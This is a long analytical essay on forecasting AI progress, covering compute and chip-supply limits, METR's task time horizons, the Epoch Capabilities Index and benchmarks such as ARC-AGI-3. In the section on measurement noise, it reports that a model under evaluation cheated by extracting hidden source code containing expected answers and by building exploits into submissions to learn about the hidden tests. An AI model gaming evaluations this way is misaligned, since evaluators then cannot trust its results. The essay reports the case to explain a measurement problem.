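*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that training compute for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. 80,000 Hours breaks a similar figure, 4.2, into three yearly factors: 2.5 from higher spending, 1.3 from faster chips, and about 1.3 from developers adapting chips to AI. Most of the growth came from higher spending, which is the factor companies would find hardest to sustain indefinitely.

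In early 2025 the largest clusters had about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and drew about 150 megawatts. Google was building one that would draw about a gigawatt, nearly seven times as much. Nvidia sold about $100 billion of AI chips in 2024. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, projected that training a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2 would cost about $10 billion. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours expects this to become possible around 2028.

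Growth in the compute used to train individual models has been less regular. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though it was more capable. This fits 80,000 Hours' account that developers slowed pretraining growth because they had found better uses for the compute, particularly RL. Nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of the compute used for the closed models of 2026, so observers infer it from results. For example, they explain the unusually high scores of Anthropic's Mythos by a larger pretraining run. Such guesses can't then be used as evidence that larger runs produce higher scores.

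Training compute also can't outgrow the total supply indefinitely. The total compute available for training and running AI grows about threefold a year, according to 80,000 Hours. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year, its share of that total would rise by two-thirds every year, and it would eventually need more chips than exist.

### How much do better algorithms add?

Developers also learn to get more from the same compute, but estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. 80,000 Hours uses a factor of about 3 a year, because the compute needed for a given performance has fallen tenfold every two years. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. Other published estimates are around 6, or between 16 and 60.

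Some of the gap probably comes from differences in what people measure. A method can save a lot of compute on mathematics and little on general text, so the estimate depends on the test. It also depends on whether better data counts as a better algorithm, and whether the saving counts when a small model has learned from a large one's answers. Matching last year's best model is easier than surpassing it, since the older model can supply training examples. The estimated saving can therefore be very high for catching up and much lower at the frontier, where it matters for AGI.

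The projected effect of a hardware slowdown depends heavily on which estimate is used. In the table, growth in training compute drops from fivefold to twofold a year, while algorithms are assumed to keep improving at the same rate.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute, at fivefold growth | Effective compute, at twofold growth | Fall in doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 6 times | 34% |
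| 6 times | 30 times | 12 times | 27% |
| 16 times | 80 times | 32 times | 21% |
| 60 times | 300 times | 120 times | 16% |

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute, so hardware may matter more than it seems to on the highest estimate. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to hardware, the number of doublings per year would fall by 57% in every row.

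### What limits growth before 2030

80,000 Hours expects compute to grow rapidly until at least 2028 and to run into limits soon afterwards, mostly because of chip production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. Production of AI chips could grow much faster than chip production as a whole because it was taking capacity from mobile phones, but it now uses around half of the most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, TSMC would have to build new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Even at its maximum output, ASML might make only enough machines for world chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would then grow by about 50% a year instead of three- to fivefold.

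At that rate, an increase that used to take two years would take five to seven if it had to come from hardware alone. 80,000 Hours estimates three to five years because better algorithms would make up part of the difference, or five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply. These estimates may be too pessimistic about chip production. TSMC invested only $150 billion over the past five years, and an industry that earned trillions from AI could pay for much faster expansion.

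Memory limits how many copies of a model can run at once, because a chip has to hold both the model and its record of each task in progress. A report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the high-speed memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions with efficient open models. Still, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a shortage soon if current trends continue, especially for agents that must keep a lot of material in memory during long tasks. Companies may then have to choose between serving customers and training the next model, because both need the same chips.

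Power looks easier to buy. Even if chip sales stayed at their current level, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would raise that share to 40% or more. Power stations take years to build and regulators can block them, but electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for power.

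Training with more compute also requires more data. Under the Chinchilla rule, 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute calls for 140 trillion tokens. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers would get there in less than six years, and people don't write new text anywhere near that fast. 80,000 Hours thinks RL largely solves this, because a model can attempt 100,000 mathematics problems and its developers can train the next model on the correct solutions. That works where a program can check the answer. Data remains scarce for work that is hard to check and that people seldom write down, so more compute may add depth in mathematics and software but much less elsewhere.

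The largest technology companies can afford a $10 billion training run. Another hundredfold increase would require trillions, which only enormous revenue from AI could justify. 80,000 Hours puts frontier AI revenue at about $100 billion a year, growing more than threefold annually, and calculates that it would reach $10 trillion around 2030 if that growth continued. The argument is partly circular, because the revenue is supposed to pay for building systems close to AGI, but earning that much would require such systems.

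### What a slowdown does to the dates

If compute grows fivefold a year, it increases 625-fold in four years. If it only doubles each year, it increases 16-fold in that time and takes more than nine years to reach 625-fold. A forecaster who correctly estimates how much compute is enough for AGI could therefore still get the date wrong by about five years by assuming the wrong growth rate.

Whitfill and colleagues modelled how growth in compute affects the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve only as fast as developers add compute for experiments.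 Because the horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates, their model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

One check compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. With the algorithms held fixed, ten times the training compute went with a time horizon nearly three times as long, and the relationship was roughly steady over four orders of magnitude. However, two families are a small sample, and the gains seemed to shrink at the highest levels of compute.

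Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the projected date was seven years later than the simple trend suggested. Delays are longest for the most demanding milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. When the researchers allowed for shrinking gains from compute, even a one-week horizon was delayed by seven years instead of two.

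The model probably overstates how much algorithmic progress depends on compute, but relaxing that assumption changes the result little. With human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth still cut growth in the time horizon by about 45%. A larger uncertainty is whether AI will speed up research without faster growth in compute, a possibility the model excludes by assumption.

The dates are also outdated. According to 80,000 Hours, the time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024. At that pace, AI would complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, before most of the slowdown. But compute growth hasn't accelerated comparably, so strict proportionality between compute and the time horizon can't explain the faster pace. A likely cause is the shift of compute into RL, but RL already takes up most of the training budget. Extending the four-month trend to 2030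 therefore assumes that developers will find another such source of improvement and have the chips to exploit it. 80,000 Hours expects at least one more by then, because new ones have appeared every year or two.

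## How long a task AI can complete

The time horizon measures depth by how long tasks take humans. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 newsletter article, explains how this solves a problem with benchmarks. Models soon master each benchmark, and their scores on the next one aren't comparable with their old scores. Human working time puts a ten-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale, so one chart can cover every model since GPT-2.

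### From timed workers to a curve

METR first gives its tasks to professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They work as fast as they can, with generally the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. For some tasks, METR uses experts' estimates instead, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

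METR then connects a model to a harness and runs it six times on every task, up to a limit on time and tokens. A program scores each attempt, and reviewers look for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. METR's original values for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). Those two points imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8.

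A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and the model usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than a single thousand-hour task.

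### The record since GPT-4

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
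| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five values date from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models using 228 tasks instead of 170. In March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape, and this lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives the figure for Opus 4.6, but Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take it literally. When METR added Mythos in May, it warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its tasks. METR can estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time only if the model fails enough of the tasks.

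*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the one-week figure is rougher than the earlier two-hour figure for GPT-5.

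The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. In January METR put it at 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Part of that acceleration comes from a change in METR's test tasks. The change cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

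Each doubling of the time horizon may not require the same gain in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data for 26 models with a more flexible curve. He found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises almost linearly with the logarithm of that time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes progress in the two years after GPT-4 look faster than it was, but it doesn't account for the later growth. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both past the flat part of the curve, the horizon rose more than fivefold in nine months, a doubling about every 3.7 months.

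The cause of the faster pace matters more for the scaling claim. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, attributes it to the shift of compute into RL and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. The November figure doesn't show a slowdown yet. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters and better harnesses, not from larger models. But in METR's January results, which used the same infrastructure and tasks for both models, GPT-4o had a horizon of 6 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 270, so most of the long-run gain probably comes from the models.

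### What the doubling time does to the dates

If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and keeps doubling at a steady rate, it will reach a working month (167 hours) after 3.4 doublings and a working year (2,000 hours) after about 7. At 80% reliability, the starting point is 4 hours, the figure for Mythos in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
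|---|---|---|---|
| One month, at 50% | January 2027 | May 2027 | January 2028 |
| One year, at 50% | November 2027 | July 2028 | December 2029 |
| One month, at 80% | July 2027 | end of 2027 | February 2029 |
| One year, at 80% | May 2028 | March 2029 | January 2031 |

The choice of growth rate shifts the date when AI reaches a month-long horizon by a year, and the date for a year-long horizon by two or more years. Requiring 80% reliability adds another six to thirteen months. The starting horizon is also uncertain. METR's interval for Mythos is 8.5 to 55 hours, a range of 2.7 doublings, or eleven months of growth at the middle rate.

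GPT-6 Astra allows a rough check of the three rates. They predict horizons of about 65, 45 and 30 hours six months after March, and Astra's 40-hour week falls between the last two. This doesn't support the fastest rate, but it can't settle which rate is right, because the test suites differ and the March figure of 16 hours was a lower bound. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September 2026, it reaches a month in April 2027 and a year in May 2028.

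### How well does anyone know the length of a long task?

Only five of the 31 tasks in METR's January suite that take eight hours or more had measured human times. Experts estimated the rest. If their estimates were off by a factor of two, the horizons of the best models would shift by one doubling, or about four months of progress. Such errors could create the whole trend only if experts overestimated more and more as tasks got longer. Nobody has ruled this out for tasks of a week or longer, which few people will be paid to attempt.

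Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. Other testers would have produced different times, though a uniformly slower group would change only the trend's level, not its slope. METR itself thinks its times are too long for a professional doing familiar work, because its testers, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers, start with no context.

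Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, rejects the premise that human time is a sensible measure of difficulty. Fithian's curve partly answers this objection. Except between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises regularly with the time a task takes people, so time works tolerably well as a measure for tasks like METR's.

METR's estimates are also noisy. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another forum post, points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously better. But METR's intervals show how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. Models that attempted the same tasks share most of that uncertainty, so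 their order is more certain than the intervals suggest.

Cheating is harder to correct for. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on its usual harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The resulting horizon depends heavily on whether METR scores a cheating attempt as a failure, scores it as a success or leaves it out. None of these options is clearly right, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly.

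### Reliability and the 50% bar

Marcus mainly objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and that it expects the same at higher success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

Toby Ord suggested a way to estimate those higher levels. In 2025 he proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of a fatal mistake during each minute of human working time that a task contains. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

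$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Under Ord's rule, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. The table compares this rule with the kind of curve METR uses, based on the original values for GPT-5.

| | Constant chance of failure | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Success on a task ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 13% |

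GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success is shorter than Ord's rule predicts. The ratio for Mythos, at most 4 hours to 16, is also below a third. These results don't cleanly refute the rule, because METR's 80% values come from a fitted curve. The obvious reason for the mismatch is that tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, as the split of GPT-5's results into thirds shows. A model fails some short tasks every time and completes some long ones every time, which flattens the overall curve even if Ord is right about each individual task.

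Both curves imply that models can do only much shorter tasks very reliably. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is 35 minutes on the first curve and 9 minutes on the second. How much this matters depends on how easy the work is to check. An employer who can easily test a program can discard failures and run the model again, though that won't help with tasks the model always fails. If mistakes are discovered only months later, the employer needs a success rate much closer to 99%.

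### Clean tasks and messy work

METR chose tasks that are self-contained, have clear goals and can be scored automatically. The tasks involve no colleagues or competitors, few have a tight budget, and very few have a penalty for mistakes. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and just over two hours in October. METR's working week is roughly 18 times as long as the October horizon.

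Some of that gap comes from measuring task length by different people's working times. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers, which would reduce the gap to less than a factor of two. The gap is wider at 80% success, where he estimates that the real horizon is 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, respectively 33 and 41 times shorter than an extrapolation of METR's trend.

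He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation. The two curves support him on reliability. They suggest that the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16 between March and October, although this estimate extends the curves to tasks much shorter than those they were fitted to. But the 50% horizon more than doubled over the same seven months, or about one doubling every five months. So agents quickly got better at long, messy tasks that they used to fail, but improved very little at finishing short ones reliably. METR's claim that trends at different levels of reliability run in parallel may not hold outside its own set of tasks.

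### Must the trend become faster than exponential?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that the horizon must eventually become infinite. People can carry out projects of any length, given enough time, so an AI that matched them on all such projects would have no length at which it fell behind. An exponential is still finite at any given date, so if AI reaches that point by a definite date, the horizon must grow faster than any exponential along the way. He also expects faster growth because each doubling should require fewer new skills than the last. Going from a ten-minute task to a twenty-minute one may take a lot of learning, whereas someone who can run a one-year project needs to learn little to run a two-year one.

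The first part of the argument assumes that AGI will arrive, so it can't be evidence that it will. It also sets a higher standard than automation requires. A company could replace most of its programmers with a system with a one-year horizon, if managers could divide longer projects into shorter ones. The second part is plausible but depends on what makes long tasks hard. A model may need to learn only once how to plan and notice its own mistakes, if those are the main difficulty. But if long tasks are hard because they require knowledge that builds up over months on the job, each doubling of the horizon could require more of the continual learning that current models lack.

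METR's data don't clearly support him. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, the kind of curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Doublings have come faster since 2024, but a single shift to a higher rate would look the same as continuing acceleration for a while. If doubling times were still getting shorter, the November update should have shown one below January's 89 days. It showed about 110 days, though on a different task suite. The dates that models calculate for AGI depend heavily on whether doubling times keep getting shorter.

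### The same trend at different heights

METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. In a follow-up study, METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with time horizons of different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A domain whose horizon is a thousandth as long as that of software is ten doublings behind. If both horizons doubled every four months, AI would reach month-long software tasks in May 2027, when it could complete only ten-minute tasks in the other domain. It would not reach month-long tasks there until September 2030. If the horizons doubled every 196 days instead, the lag would be more than five years.

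Scaling depth and breadth together should produce growth in many domains at once, whether through transfer or coverage. Ability also varies a lot within one company's technical work. On their own, OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. The tasks may differ in length, which could explain some of the spread.

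Tasks that require judgment are harder to place on the scale. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its own research, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" for every model from a year earlier. But METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how fast models will improve at them.

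A longer horizon might not help much with open-ended work. Choosing a research direction can take a good scientist an afternoon, but it can be harder for a model than a week of programming because no program can score the choice. Yin and colleagues found that small models gain much less at open-ended work from training on checkable problems than from training on that work directly. If the same is true of the largest models, their horizon in software could reach a year while their judgment about what to build remained poor.

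## How many kinds of task AI can do

The usual evidence for breadth is statistical: models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

### One factor behind many tests

Psychologists found long ago that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and they call the trait that would explain this the general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found the same pattern in 591 language models. One factor accounted for 66% of the variation in their scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts it at 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

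The pattern is useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, started from the problem that an ordinary scaling experiment often includes only three to five models from one family. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so results from one may not hold for another. They therefore took 77 models from many families and condensed each model's benchmark scores into three numbers, $s_i$. A model's score on some other task is then roughly

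$$\text{score}_i \approx \sigma(\alpha + \beta^{\top} s_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to that task. They fitted the constants on weaker models and used them to predict stronger ones. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), this worked better than predicting from compute or number of parameters, even for some abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly.

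Correlated scores across subjects don't show that models have one general ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary and running speed would correlate strongly because both improve with age, although learning words doesn't make anyone run faster. Similarly, newer language models are usually trained with more compute, on better data and on more subjects, so their scores would rise together even if nothing they learned in one subject helped with another.

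Comparing models of about the same age reduces this effect. The table shows three flagship models from autumn 2026, using scores from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

| Benchmark | Claude Fable or Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
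| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |

Of the three models, Gemini ranks last in programming and research but first in business workflows. Three models are too few to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if shared growth explains a good part of the common factor.

Ilić and Gignac also doubted that their benchmarks were varied enough. They declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they would expect true AGI to show up in spatial tests as well as verbal ones. Their method also misses any kind of task on which every model scores zero, because scores that don't vary can't affect the factor.

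### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known single score for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI assumes that each model $m$ has one ability $C_m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $a_b$:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A program finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. No model needs to have taken every test, because models with no tests in common can be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. If a benchmark's steepness were 0.2, a model 10 points above its difficulty would score 88% and a model 20 points above it 98%. Even stronger models would all score close to 100%, so harder benchmarks would be needed to distinguish them clearly.

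Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for a model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The scale has no maximum, and no value on it means AGI. These are some of the models that led the index when they came out, from Epoch AI's data of September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
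| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Scores shift a little whenever Epoch AI adds results, and GPT-4 has a score of 125.8 in another edition. Epoch AI later scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, slightly above the 165 that the trend implied for its release date.

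The best score rose much faster from 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and estimates that progress became 90% faster. A later analysis finds a rise of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the non-reasoning models before them. Reasoning doesn't explain the whole change, because non-reasoning models had sped up too. Their best score rose by 10 points in less than eleven months, from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The earlier trend also looks slow partly because it starts with GPT-4, which no model surpassed for almost a year.

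When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, that would be a doubling about every four months, close to METR's recent trend. The broad index and the software-heavy time horizon therefore show a similar pace, though many of the benchmarks behind the index are also about software and mathematics.

### Ten domains and a zero

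*A Definition of AGI* starts with a list of what a mind should be able to do, then looks at how models score. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The paper divides the list into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score.

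| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

A straight line through the two totals reaches 100% in early 2029. But the score for storing new memories did not change, and we can't predict from the trend in the totals when someone will fix this. That domain is close to continual learning, one of the most plausible candidates for what AI still lacks.

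Averages are bad at showing this sort of gap. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the total with different kinds of mean, some of which penalise weak domains more heavily. Here is what happens to an imaginary system that scores 90% in nine domains:

| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 81% | 57% | 9% |
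| 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% |
| 50% | 86% | 85% | 83% |

The arithmetic mean falls only slightly when an ability is missing. The geometric mean is too sensitive to a missing ability, since it jumps from 0% to 57% when the score in the weakest domain rises from zero to just above zero. GPT-5's geometric mean is 0%, which is about as misleading as 57%. For this purpose, the full list of ten scores is more useful than any of the means.

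The zero also depends on the rules of the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the psychological theory fixes the domains, but the researchers choose how to weight and combine them and under what conditions to test memory. A model would presumably score higher on memory if it were allowed to save notes and search them later.

The paper's scores stop at GPT-5, but a newer test, Epoch AI's EBR-bench, measures some of the same abilities. It has models play a complex board game repeatedly to see whether they improve. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from this experience. In November 2026, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A jagged system is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, and under most definitions a system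 that is jagged enough isn't AGI.

### How models fared on puzzles made to be new

The tests that come closest to measuring transfer use puzzles that models have had little chance to practise. When ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's test, came out in March 2025, leading models scored below 10%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that the best commercial model had reached 37.6% by the end of that year. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026.

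ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. Its 135 environments are small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. People with no preparation solved all of them. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes, $a$, compared with the second-best of ten first-time human players, $h$:

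$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Squaring makes the scale harsh. An agent that solved every level in three times as many moves as that person would get 11%, and halving its moves would raise its score to 44%. So a low score doesn't always mean failure, and a fast rise can partly reflect tidier play. These are the best results on ARC Prize's like-for-like setup, with the steps between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*:

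| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at launch | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

This is not what the models' ECI scores would suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 score within a point of each other, and GPT-5.5 is less than three points behind them.

Astra also scored 99.9%, in a different harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. A game takes many moves, and each move is a separate request to the model. The Standard harness passes on only the notes the model saves, so the model has to work out again anything it didn't write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

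| Thinking effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More thinking adds 24 points in the Standard harness and almost none in the other. Astra could evidently work out the games, but lost points when it failed to keep track of its earlier reasoning.

In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) raised the question of which score should count. With the same two features, Sol got 38.3%, up from 7.8%. That is nearly five times the earlier score, not three, so the two runs probably differed in some other way as well. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet answered that a harness built for the benchmark is off limits but general settings open to every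 customer are fair. With a harness that people had written for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Nobody tailored the Provider Adapter to a game, so 99.9% seems the better guide to what customers can get from Astra, and 62.7% the better figure for comparing it with other companies' models.

Other tests are hard because they require expertise. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of the original set in July 2025, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on a corrected set. Vellum, a software company, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% and notes that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. Claude is not an OpenAI model, so its high score makes it unlikely that this access explains most of the progress. Humanity's Last Exam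 collects expert questions from over a hundred academic subjects, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on a version of it. Both tests require depth, but even with a hundred subjects they cover only one kind of task, because the model always gets a complete question with a known answer.

### Samples of paid work

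Benchmarks built from real jobs give very different results. OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, with tasks that experienced professionals had written for 44 occupations. Other professionals compared a model's document, spreadsheet or slides with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's nearly half the time. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animations, architectural plans and games. The best agent tested completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept.

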